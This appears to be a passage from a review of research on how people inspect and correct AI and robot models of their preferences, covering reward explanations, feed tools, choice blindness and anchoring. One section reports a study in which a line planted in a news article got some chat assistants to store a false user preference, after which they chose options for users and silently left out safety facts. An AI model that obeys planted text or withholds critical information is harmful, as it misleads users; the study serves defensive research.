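Explanations that only name a feature don't show people what the robot is getting wrong about it. When the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants moved the arm closer to demonstrate a safe working distance, while others kept it as far away as possible. These two kinds of demonstration push the robot's estimate in opposite directions. A rollout could have shown people whether the robot was going too close. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a visual display to the explanation but didn't test the combination.

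Five people preferred the explanation, five the rollout and two no guidance, and people found the three conditions about equally demanding. One person liked rollouts because making the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" was easier than starting from nothing.

### One push can fit several features

Even someone who identifies the problem can teach the robot the wrong lesson. Suppose the woman in the first example drags the arm away because she sees it pass too close to the laptop, which has a cup beside it.

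| | Distance from laptop | Distance from cup | Length of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original motion | 10 cm | 12 cm | 80 cm |
| She drags the arm | 30 cm | 32 cm | 95 cm |
| She moves the laptop instead | 30 cm | 12 cm | 80 cm |

If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, the drag shows only that

20 × (weight on laptop distance) + 20 × (weight on cup distance) > 15 × (cost per centimetre of path).

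She may care about the laptop, the cup or both. The drag also changes the arm's posture and its distance from the edge of the table, so a real robot has more explanations to choose from.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes letting people move the laptop instead. Its system, FERRET, replays the robot's motion unchanged while the person edits a virtual copy of the scene until the motion is acceptable. Because the robot's path and posture stay the same, they can't explain why the person made the edit. She can also express preferences unrelated to where the arm goes, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop. She can replace a full cup with an empty one to show that the contents matter.

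In one test, the robot had to learn to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. When the researchers corrected only the robot's motion, every model they tried learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right rule. Two others avoided too wide an area, and an older method never linked the preference to the laptop, because its inputs contained too little information about the scene. So a better kind of correction helps only if the value model can represent what the person changed.

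Scene edits don't remove all ambiguity. Moving the laptop away from the arm may also move it away from the cup, and the robot could conclude that the laptop and cup shouldn't be close together. The edit also doesn't show how long a detour the robot should take to avoid the laptop. Ngui and colleagues think edits that make the motion only just acceptable could help with this, but they haven't tried it. They made all the corrections in their experiments themselves, so we don't know whether other people would find scene edits natural or make them accurately.

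### Seeing behaviour and knowing the weights

A robot could also state its reward function instead of demonstrating it, for example by telling people it will travel up to 16 cm further to avoid a laptop. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people could teach a robot more efficiently if they knew where the gaps in its learning were.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many ways of explaining a reward function. Stating the function directly worked well whether it had few features or many, but people found it more demanding to be given all or nearly all of the information. Grouping related features worked next best, and it reduced people's workload when there were many features. Grouping could mean stating one rule about electronics instead of separate weights for laptops,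 phones and cameras.

Telling people a robot's reward function unsurprisingly helps them understand it, but understanding it is partly separate from being able to predict the robot's behaviour. Lindsay Sanneman, who did this research at MIT with Julie Shah, tested four measures of how well a person's reward function matches a robot's. Sanneman (2023) found in *Transparent Value Alignment* that the measures reflected two underlying components: agreement about features and weights, and agreement about behaviour. For example, a person may know exactly how much weight a robot gives to avoiding laptops but not foresee that it will move hot coffee past her head to avoid one.

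People who better understand the features of a reward function don't always better understand the behaviour it produces. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, gave people simplified explanations of reward functions in two settings, navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples. In both, people who saw more accurate explanations understood the features better. But they understood the behaviour better only in the grid setting, perhaps because the displays in the sample-collection setting were more complicated.

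Combining displays may help. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested two displays with 124 people. Bars broke down the reward an agent expected, and a map highlighted what the agent was attending to. The bars improved people's understanding significantly only when shown with the map.

These studies tested whether people understood a reward function, but a small study of reward design tested whether they could correct one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight weights in a reward function for a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. An expert on the research team had already picked the better clip in each of a set of pairs. Whenever participants changed a weight, they could see the total reward their function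 now gave each clip, and so whether it ranked each pair as the expert had.

Six of the 11 also saw a single score for overall agreement. If there are no ties, the score is

(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs,

so agreeing on 12 pairs out of 15 gives 0.6. Agents trained on these participants' final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five participants. Those who saw the score also found the task less demanding. The difference in landings was only just significant (p = .042), and with so few people it could easily be much smaller in reality. Both groups saw the implications of their weights, so if the result holds up, it shows that a summary makes those implications easier to use.

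Unlike a rollout, this display doesn't require training an agent first, because the clips already exist. But a fixed set of clips has the weakness that the Pong test revealed. A reward function can agree with the expert about every clip and still lead an agent to do something no clip shows. Muslimani and colleagues took their clips from agents trained on different reward functions, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

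The participants were also trying to match someone else's preferences, so there was a right answer. Feedback can be very effective in that situation. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) had 20 people teach a robot arm by rating its movements. Half of them practised with the ideal rating displayed next to their own, and they became better teachers even on a skill they hadn't practised. People teaching a robot their own values can't get this kind of feedback, because nobody has the ideal ratings to show them.

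### Checking whether a correction helped

After correcting a robot, people may want to watch it again to see whether it has improved. Repeating the situation they just corrected can be misleading, even though it is the obvious check.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 people and a simple computer game. An agent moved around a board, gaining points for blue and green balls and losing points for red balls and lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched it play and replaced any moves they disagreed with. A program then picked the ready-made agent that best matched all their corrections so far. Most participants saw the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. A control group saw no comparison and always got the new one.

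In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent on the board that people had just corrected, but only 65% raised its average score across 18 different boards, even though everyone knew the scoring rules.

People who compared the agents on the board they had just corrected often missed these failures. When an update hadn't improved the agent's average score, they correctly kept the old agent 42.0% of the time. Another group, who compared them on the board where the agents' scores differed most, did so 72.7% of the time. This group also ended up with better agents than people who saw a random board or no comparison. Correcting the hiker's planner about one offer similarly made it wrong about another that she wasn't looking at.

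People weren't good judges of which display was more useful. Those who saw the same board again rated their display higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, presumably because they could see the agent making the moves they had asked for. A designer who relied on user satisfaction could therefore choose the display that hides more failures.

The researchers used the scoring rules to find the most revealing board, but a system still learning someone's values doesn't have those rules. It could instead look for a situation in which its old and new reward functions lead to very different behaviour, and ask the person which she prefers. This might not work as well, because the largest difference in behaviour may be one she doesn't care about. The agents in the game also came from a bank of six with quite different preferences, so the differences in their behaviour were probably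 easier to spot than those caused by a small change in one weight.

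## Does correcting a model's inferences make it predict people better?

A woman picks a quiet family drama over a war film. The program learning her tastes then displays the statement "You aren't into action intensity". But she loves action films and is just tired tonight, so she removes the statement.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether such corrections help a model predict people's other choices. The corrections helped in three of four comparisons, by 2 to 5 percentage points. But people corrected statements about their values rather than the model's predictions of their choices in new cases, so the results are only indirect evidence on whether showing people implied choices helps.

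### How the program finds named tastes

The program describes each film by 4,096 numbers, which a language model computes from the film's plot, genres, director and cast. Twenty choices can't determine 4,096 weights, and nobody could tell whether the weight on any one number was right. The researchers therefore look for a few named dimensions.

1. A language model reads 100 pairs of films and suggests five reasons why someone might choose each film over the other.
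2. It groups the reasons into about 50 themes and condenses these into a short list of dimensions.
3. For each dimension, it compares many pairs of films and judges which film has more of it. A Bradley–Terry model turns these judgements into a score for every film.
4. A regression finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best reproduces the scores.

The researchers did this for films and for everyday moral dilemmas, using ten dimensions for each. The film dimensions include emotional depth, humour and suspense, and the dilemma dimensions include moral integrity, privacy and adherence to tradition.

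The ten dimensions capture only about 15% of the variation between options. People can edit statements about these dimensions but can't add new ones, so someone who chooses mainly by favourite actor can't express that preference.

### How edits enter the model

After each choice, the program finds the three dimensions on which the two films differ most, relative to the largest difference on each dimension. It then infers the woman's taste on these dimensions from her choice. For example, if she picks the film with much less action, it infers that she dislikes action. It describes each taste using one of five levels: "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "are indifferent to", "like" and "love".

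These statements come from the latest choice alone, not from everything the model has learned so far, so removing one doesn't always correct a mistake in the fitted model. It may just tell the program that the latest choice had another cause.

The program averages a person's responses for each dimension. In this example, the five levels are scored −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, though the real values depend on how much films differ on that dimension. Over the session, the woman, who loves comedies, sees four statements about humour, one with "like", one with "love" and two with "aren't into". If she can only affirm or remove statements, she keeps the first two and removes the others. A removed statement counts as 0, the same as indifference, so her average is (1 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.75. If she can change the levels, she sets all four to "love", and her average is 2.

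These averages, m, act as a prior, which is a starting estimate that her choices can override. The program looks for the weights w that minimise

−Σ log P(choice given w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − m‖².

The first term is large when the model gives a low probability to something she chose. The second keeps the weights small, so that a few choices don't produce extreme ones. The third penalises weights that are far from m, and μ sets how much the program trusts her feedback compared with her choices. If μ is zero, it ignores the feedback. (Before this step, the program rescales m to the same overall size as the weights fitted to her choices alone.)

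Every new choice adds to the first term, while μ stays the same. Feedback should therefore matter most early on, as it did in the learning curves.

### What the two experiments found

The researchers preregistered both experiments. In the first, 450 people picked which of two actions from moral dilemmas seemed more ethical or understandable. In the second, 449 people picked which of two films they would rather watch. Everyone made 20 choices. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of people to make choices only, a third to also affirm or remove each statement, and a third to also choose each statement's level.

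They measured accuracy by leaving out each choice in turn and predicting it from the rest. The table compares models that used the feedback with models fitted to the same choices without it.

| Feedback | Accuracy, tuned settings | Accuracy, settings used in the session | Preference for the edited summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas: affirm or remove | +4.5 points | +1.8 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas: choose a level | +2.3 points | +1.1 points | +0.64 |
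| Films: affirm or remove | −0.7 points | +0.1 points | +1.07 |
| Films: choose a level | +2.6 points | +0.5 points | +1.37 |

The researchers chose the tuned settings after the experiment, using the values of μ, λ and the five levels that worked best for other participants. The last column shows average ratings on a six-point scale, where a positive number means people preferred the summary of their values that used their feedback.

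The largest gain, 4.5 points, is only about one more correct prediction in every 22 choices. To get it, people had to respond to 60 statements as well as make their 20 choices, and they could have spent that extra time making more choices.

The gains also depend on tuning. At the settings used in the session, only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend running a pilot with about 50 people before using the method in a new domain.

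People compared the summaries during the session, so they saw summaries from the untuned models. They liked the edited summaries best in the film experiment, where feedback had improved those models by half a point at most. This may be because the edited summaries repeated statements they had just approved.

People also saw one prediction from each model, for pairs of options on which the two models usually disagreed. In every condition, they rated the predictions of the model with feedback as more accurate. This was the closest the experiments came to showing people implied choices, but people could only rate the predictions, not correct them.

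### Where the extra accuracy may have come from

A better set of dimensions seems to have helped more than the corrections did. Among people who made choices only, models using the ten named dimensions were 8.1 points more accurate on dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate on films than models using ten random combinations of the 4,096 numbers. Random combinations are a weak baseline, though. A standard statistical method that finds the ten combinations with the most variation did about as well as the named dimensions on films and somewhat worse on dilemmas. Using named dimensions therefore didn't reduce accuracy, and people could read and edit them.

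Part of the gain from feedback may not depend on people's judgement. If the woman affirms every statement, m is the average of what her choices suggested, so the program uses the same choices in two different ways. This could improve predictions even if she clicked "affirm" without reading. The experiments didn't test this by fitting a model as if everyone had affirmed every statement.

When the researchers leave out a choice to test accuracy, they should also leave out the feedback that followed it, because the suggested levels reveal which film the person picked. They don't say whether they did this. If they didn't, the gains in the table could be too high. Affirming statements about films produced no gain, however, which suggests that any such effect was small.

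Choosing levels improved predictions on dilemmas by 5.7 points for simulated people, at the settings used in the session, and by 1.1 points for real people. The simulated people's feedback matched their true preferences except for occasional slips. The gain may have been smaller for real people because they can't describe their values as accurately as the simulation assumed.

### Talking through examples first

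The statements in these experiments use dimensions that the researchers fixed in advance, whereas people in a conversation can use their own. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested this with a game in which a blue agent picks apples on a grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. They asked 21 people to teach a language model what it means for the agent to behave respectfully.

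The system works in two loops. In the first, the person watches a few very different clips and explains whether the agent is being respectful in each. The language model then guesses which features she is using and suggests others. An earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), gives an example. The model infers that she cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and asks if she also wants to consider whether the agent picks up rubbish or steals apples. After replying, she can explain the clips again if her view has changed.

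In the second loop, the system looks for clips that it finds hard to judge. It measures its uncertainty about a clip as

1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|.

If the language model gives the two labels probabilities of 55% and 45%, its uncertainty is 0.9; at 95% and 5%, it is 0.1. The person explains her view of the most uncertain clip, and the system adds her explanation to the conversation. To judge a new clip, the model reads the whole conversation and picks the more probable label, without a separate fitting step.

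She can correct what the model infers about her features, as in the film experiment. But the second loop doesn't show her how the model would label the clip, so she never sees an implied choice.

A second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. In both studies, participants labelled 50 new cases after the conversation, and the researchers tested the models on 20 of them. One baseline was a language model given examples chosen in the same way and people's explanations of them, but no discussion of features. The others were small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's labels.

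| Model | Respectful behaviour | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the full conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with explained examples only | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

(For respectful behaviour, the figures are averages of the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful clips, so guessing would score 50%.)

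The discussion of features improved accuracy by 9 points in the first study and 12 in the second. The second gain is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 27 points. Only 7 of 21 people in the first study and 1 of 9 in the second chose to start again, so most of the benefit probably came from answering the model's questions about features rather than from revising earlier explanations.

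These studies also allow a rough comparison between the conversation and plain labelling. Going by how long people took to label all 50 cases, 30 labels would have taken about eight minutes in the first study, on respectful behaviour, and seven in the second, on car dilemmas. In the first study, the conversation took an average of 16 minutes and gave better predictions than the labels. In the second, it took 18 minutes and gave much worse predictions.

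The difference makes some sense, because people disagreed more about respect and used 12 different features to judge it, some of which depended on a sequence of moves. A network trained on 30 labels has little chance of learning those features. For the car dilemmas, the researchers gave the networks 26 numbers describing each case, so the networks had much less to learn. The language model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a current model might learn much more from the same conversations.

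Participants gave the test labels after the conversation, and some said it had changed their idea of respect. Blair and colleagues therefore measured how well each model predicted people's views after the conversation. This may have disadvantaged the baseline, which had only the explanations of examples and not the conversation.

### Models that vote on people's behalf

Before language models could hold these conversations, Lee and colleagues had participants at 412 Food Rescue choose between a model fitted to them and their own rule. To help them choose, the researchers showed them a visualisation of each, along with example decisions. This came closer to showing implied choices than the two newer studies did. Of the 23 participants who began, 15 completed all the individual sessions, and the others dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed.

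The chosen models then voted on each donation by ranking all the possible recipients. With ten recipients, a model's top-ranked recipient got nine points, the second got eight and the last got none. The recipient with the most points overall went to the top of the list that staff would see. On past donations, this system distributed food more fairly than the human dispatchers had, without making the trips less efficient. The participants felt confident that their models represented them, but the study had no comparison group that skipped the inspection, so we can't tell how much the inspection helped.

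A model that votes on someone's behalf keeps making decisions she never sees. If it has misunderstood her, she may not find out.

### Assistants that remember preferences

Chat assistants now create a similar problem when they save notes about their users and apply them in later conversations. A note such as "Prefers short, simple answers" is a crude model of the user's values. In November 2026, Cahyono's *Remembered as Brief* tested how such notes affect the advice people get.

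The test included 20 questions whose answers depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy life insurance that covers a fixed period or the user's whole life. Cahyono put these questions to five models and counted how often each picked an option without explaining the trade-off. When memory held only neutral facts about the user, the models did this in 0 to 3% of answers.

| Model | Note that the user prefers short, simple answers | After reading a web page with a planted preference |
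|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 0% |

In the planted condition, the user asked the assistant to summarise a news article that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek always saved the line as the user's own preference for very short answers without warnings, while Claude Haiku never did.

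An assistant can answer briefly and still leave the decision to the user. For example, "Term is cheaper, whole life builds savings. Which matters more to you?" is 12 words. Someone who asks for brevity probably wants an answer like that, not for the assistant to choose her insurance.

The notes also led the models to leave out important facts. After Gemini saved the planted preference, Cahyono asked it where to put a petrol generator to keep it out of the rain. It answered "Under an eave or awning" and didn't mention carbon monoxide. When models left out critical information because of a stated preference for short answers, 78 to 96% of the answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

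Letting people read their stored preferences would help with the planted note, because the user would see a preference she had never expressed. It would help much less with the note about short answers, which is true, so she would have no reason to delete it. To find the problem, she would need to see what the assistant does because of the note, such as recommending whole life insurance without mentioning the cost.

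Cahyono also tested a remedy that doesn't rely on the user noticing anything. The model first lists one to three points the user must know, without seeing any notes about her preferences, and then writes a simple answer that includes those points. When the notes described an anxious user who wanted brief answers, and the user also asked the model to keep it simple, the rate of deciding for the user fell from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek, from 35% to 5% for Gemini, and from 40% to zero for Claude Haiku.

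It isn't yet clear how much harm such notes do. A language model wrote the scenarios, another checked them, and Cahyono was the only human reviewer. The five models were all inexpensive. In a further test, GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan based on each answer. Its plans were bad about as often with the planted preference as without it, perhaps because it already had the missing facts, which human users might lack.

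### What people notice and repair

More evidence about how people correct stored preferences comes from social media than from chat assistants. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) built a tool that lets people shape their feeds on the social network Bluesky. After an initial study with seven people, they asked ten people to try three versions.

The simplest version had buttons for seeing more or fewer posts like the current one. The second added filters, requests in plain language, and a list of stored preferences that people could edit. The third also showed the topics the tool had detected in each post, why the post had appeared, and how each stored preference was affecting the feed. It kept a history so people could undo changes.

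For seven of the ten participants, the tool wrongly inferred why they had reacted to a post. One person pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the tool inferred that they disliked art and design. Another objected to a news outlet rather than the topic of its article. Topic labels on each post helped with some of these errors. When a post was about both Elon Musk and podcasts, one participant could ask for more of one topic and less of the other.

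Six people noticed a problem by reading the resulting feed. In each case, the tool had changed the feed in the right direction but by too much. One person marked a handful of food posts as preferred and got a feed full of food. To fix problems, five people edited the stored preferences directly, and four reset the feed or went back to an earlier version. In the coffee-carrying study, naming a feature worked better than showing people a rollout. In the feed study, people used both kinds of information, spotting errors in the tool's behaviour and then correcting them in words.

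Seeing a list of their preferences didn't tell people how those preferences would combine. One participant could see every entry but couldn't predict how changing one would interact with the others. Nine of the ten participants trusted how the third version interpreted them and eight trusted the first, but only six trusted the second, which showed people their stored preferences but not how those preferences affected the feed. Because the study had only ten people and the simplest version always came first, these differences could easily be due to chance or order, though they fit what people said in the interviews.

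People may choose not to fix an error even when they see it and know how to correct it, as three participants did. Seven expected to use the buttons constantly while reading but to open the list only every week or two. One of them expected to need the list mainly to undo the effects of their own quick reactions. Goyal and colleagues call the build-up of outdated or mistaken entries "preference debt", and suggest that tools should flag contradictions and let temporary preferences expire.

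The sessions lasted about 75 minutes, and Goyal and colleagues didn't measure whether the repairs improved the feeds or helped the tool predict what people wanted. Pilot ranks posts by fixed rules, so deleting an entry reliably removes its effect. The language model in a chat assistant reads its notes along with the rest of the conversation, so it may keep giving short answers for other reasons after the user deletes the note about them. Goyal and colleagues propose testing whether a change to a visible preference reliably changes what a system does later. The insurance buyer could run a simple version of this test by deleting the note about short answers, asking the same question in a new conversation, and checking whether the answer now explains the trade-off.

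## Can the display change what people say they want?

Suppose a woman has judged several dozen pairs of kidney patients, and a model fitted to her answers predicts her choice for a new pair. Patient A would gain 25 years of life from a transplant, has two elderly dependants and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one dependant and has waited seven. The system displays the prediction that she would probably choose B, and she agrees.

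She may have recognised a preference she already had, in which case her answer is weak evidence that the model is right. She may have had no firm view and deferred to the system, in which case her answer reflects the system's influence more than her values. Or she may have formed a preference on the spot, perhaps because the display made her think about the longer wait. The worth of that new preference depends on whether she will keep it and whether she had good reasons for it. The system records the same "yes" in all three cases.

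### Preferences that form during the questions

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed two decades of evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, rather than reporting a settled order of preferences as classical theories of choice assume. For example, someone may choose one gamble over another but give the rejected one a higher score when asked to rate both. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson similarly argued that people build a preference from whichever considerations seem relevant at the time.

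In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the ratings that companies and researchers use to train chatbots. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues call the first case a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. They call the second a constructed preference, because a neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the reader has in mind.

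A constructed preference can still be worth learning. One volunteer at 412 Food Rescue was already writing a rule about organisations' size when they decided that size shouldn't matter, and people in conjoint studies seem to learn what they want by working through realistic choices. If the woman had never thought about waiting times and the display prompts her to, her new answer may be better than her old one. A system that rejected every change as a distortion would lose the most useful thing a feedback stage can produce.

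This is hard to tell apart from deference. If she is asked why, a good reason can help the system identify which feature to look at, but it doesn't rule out deference, because people also give reasons for choices they never made.

### Defending the wrong choice

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photos of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photo the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Some justified the choice with a feature that only the rejected face had. Their explanations were as confident and detailed as the ones they gave for their real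 choices.

The researchers called this choice blindness, and it also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), people sampled two jams or two teas and picked one. The experimenters secretly switched the contents, then had people try their choice again while explaining it. People noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they noticed no more than half.

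Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with the kind of judgement used to train language models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for their reasons showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as their choice. They did not object to 91% of these swaps. One person was shown the answer they had rejected about why people call Lucifer the morning star. It wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, but the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

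People sometimes notice a swap without objecting to it. Some of Wu's participants gave reasons that fitted the response they had actually chosen, and nine who never objected to a swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed the website had a fault. But a system that records only clicks can't distinguish them from people who didn't notice.

### Do the swapped choices last?

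Researchers can easily mistake noise for a change in preference. In a common experiment, people rate some paintings, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them all again. The chosen painting tends to go up and the rejected one down, as if choosing had changed what people like. But Chen and Risen found the same pattern when people gave both ratings before choosing, so the choice couldn't have caused it. A single rating is an imprecise measure of what someone likes, and the choice reveals which painting they preferred, so the second rating tends to move in the same direction as the choice.

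Swapping choices at random avoids this problem, because a random swap carries no information about what the person likes. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) used the card trick on 40 people, who then chose from every pair again without any tricks.

| Pairs | Chose the same face the second time |
|---|---|
| No swap | 93% |
| Swap | 57% |
| Swap that the person noticed | 83% |
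| Swap that the person didn't notice | 44% |

When people hadn't noticed the swap, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected than the one they had preferred. They also rated the rejected faces higher at the end, when they saw each face on its own. So a false belief about what they had chosen changed their next choice, at least within the same session.

The effect is probably weaker when people have more at stake or firmer views. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which covered investments and pensions, 62% of the responses from people who didn't notice a swap still fitted their original preference, and 20% implied that their preference had changed significantly.

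An honest feedback stage also differs from these experiments because it tells people what a model predicts, not what they chose. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan in which people "chose" between options that they couldn't consciously see. They later liked the chosen option more if they believed they had made the choice themselves, but not if they thought a computer had made it. "The model predicts that you would choose B" may therefore be safer than "You prefer B". A chat assistant that saves a false note about a user's preferences, and later repeats it as something the user said, is much closer to the card trick.

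Rejections can mislead too. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people rejected outcomes they had wanted if they reached them through a wrong movement. They were very confident in these rejections, and their later preferences changed. The woman in the kidney example might likewise reject a correct prediction if she sees it after pressing the wrong button.

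### Predictions that pull people's ratings

People can also be influenced by a prediction that they know comes from a computer. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In the laboratory experiments of *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), people rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and the ratings a recommender system had predicted for them pulled their own in the same direction.

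*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* found something similar when people were buying songs. The researchers assigned recommendations at random, so the recommendations contained no information about anyone's taste. They still affected how much people were willing to pay, even after the researchers controlled for preferences.

Anchoring makes a model look more accurate than it is, and it can also distort the next version of the model. Suppose someone would rate a film 3 out of 5 without seeing a prediction, but the system shows her a prediction of 4. If that pulls her rating 30% of the way toward 4, she gives the film 3.3. Refitting the model to that rating then builds part of the original prediction error into its estimate of her taste.

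### Leading people to fit the model

Some researchers influence people's answers deliberately. A system that learns from comparisons relies on a model of how people make them, and if that model is wrong, the system can learn the wrong values. The usual remedy is to improve the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to answer the way the model assumes.

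The participants compared short clips of a delivery van in a simple game. The van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. In one clip, for example, it might make three moves away from the destination and pick up a coin, and in another it might make three moves straight towards the destination.

| | Coin clip | Direct clip |
|---|---|---|
| Points during the clip | −2 | −3 |
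| Points lost compared with the best route | 5 | 0 |

Someone who counts only the points in each clip prefers the coin clip, while someone who judges how well the van is driving prefers the direct one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other.

The simplest method was to display the relevant number beside each clip, without telling people to use it. About 40 people saw each kind of number, and 42 saw neither. People who saw a number made choices that fitted its rule significantly better than the choices of people who saw neither (p < .01). The second method was to train people in a rule, with ten people per group. Training worked for both rules in the same game, but only for the points rule in a new game. The third method was to change the wording of the question, with nine people per group. Asking which path "has better immediate outcomes",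 instead of which one people prefer, shifted answers slightly towards the points rule, while a question about good decision-making had no significant effect.

People didn't necessarily agree with the rule they were following. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in the points rule rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained in the other rule. Training in the points rule made people's answers fit the model better, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed worse than those learned from untrained people's answers. The researchers attributed this to a technical problem with learning from that rule. Whatever the cause, a model can predict people's answers better without having learned better values.

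Everyone in these experiments first learned how the game was scored, so the study tested how people turn known goals into answers, not whether a display changes their goals. But a feedback stage often displays similar numbers, such as a fit score for each treatment, and the result suggests that people will use a number simply because it is displayed.

### How often answers change with no display at all

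People also change their answers when nobody has tried to influence them. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to judge some cases more than once. On the three hard cases, which included the kidney pair at the start of this section, people departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time. (The researchers also listed the weight and ability to work for each kidney patient.) Only five of the 52 people in the main analysis answered every repeated case the same way each time.

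It would be a mistake to conclude that this is the revision rate to expect by chance. A revision is a difference between two answers, and either of them could be the unusual one. For someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time, the chance that two answers differ is

2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24%.

The average across the group is lower, about 17 to 20% using the spread that Boerstler and colleagues report, because some people rarely change their answers and others often do. So if a fifth of people change their answers to hard cases after seeing a model's predictions, the display may have had no effect.

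People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. They wavered most when a model fitted to their answers scored the two patients about equally. Some may have been indifferent between the patients, in which case switching is consistent with stable values.

Refitting a model on new answers changes its predictions too. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with about 73% for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session, since even models fitted to a perfectly consistent imaginary person agreed on only 89%. So if a feedback stage changes a model's predictions in a tenth of cases, that isn't evidence that it has corrected anything.

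The baseline matters even more in studies that count only answers that differ from the model's prediction. Suppose the woman chooses A 86% of the time, and the model correctly predicts A. Sometimes she chooses B, and the system shows her its prediction. If she then answers afresh and the display has no effect on her, she will still choose A 86% of the time. A researcher could wrongly report that the display corrected 86% of people's errors.

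The right baseline also depends on how the system asks. People rarely change an answer that is still on the screen, as with the confirmation window in the kidney study and the placebo revisions in the retirement study. The control group should therefore see the same screens as everyone else, except for the prediction.

### What a false prediction can reveal

The most direct test for deference is to show people some predictions that the model didn't make. Suppose people judge a set of hard kidney cases without any display. A week later, they judge each case again after seeing a prediction that contradicts their first answer. Some predictions are the model's own, and others are the reverse of what it predicts. People change their answers after 30% of the model's own predictions and 20% of the reversed ones.

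Without the false predictions, the researchers might have concluded that the model corrected 30% of the answers. But 20% of people also changed their answers after seeing a prediction that was wrong according to the model. Some people might have changed their answers anyway, so the researchers also need a group that sees no predictions to work out how much of the 30% was a response to the display. The table gives two possible results for that group.

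| | Real prediction | False prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after seeing it | 30% | 20% |
| Possibility 1: changed without seeing it | 12% | 12% |
| Effect of the display | 18 points | 8 points |
| Possibility 2: changed without seeing it | 25% | 10% |
| Effect of the display | 5 points | 10 points |

In the first possibility, 12 of every 30 changes that followed a real prediction would have happened anyway. If false predictions measure how readily people follow any prediction, another 8 happened because people deferred to the prediction. That leaves 10, a third of the total, that depended on the prediction being the model's own.

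The second possibility is realistic because the two kinds of prediction appear in different cases. A real prediction can contradict someone only when the model disagrees with her first answer, and many such answers are slips that she would have reversed anyway. A false prediction contradicts her only when the model agrees with her first answer, and that answer is more likely to be her usual one. Once the researchers allow for this difference, they find that the real predictions had less effect than the false ones.

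Even the 10-point difference in the first possibility does not isolate recognition. A real prediction may be more persuasive just because it is closer to what she usually says. A false one may help her if her reaction to it makes her think of something she had overlooked. In a small study, the difference could also easily be due to chance. With 100 predictions of each kind, each shown to a different person, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 22 points. Researchers would need roughly 290 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.

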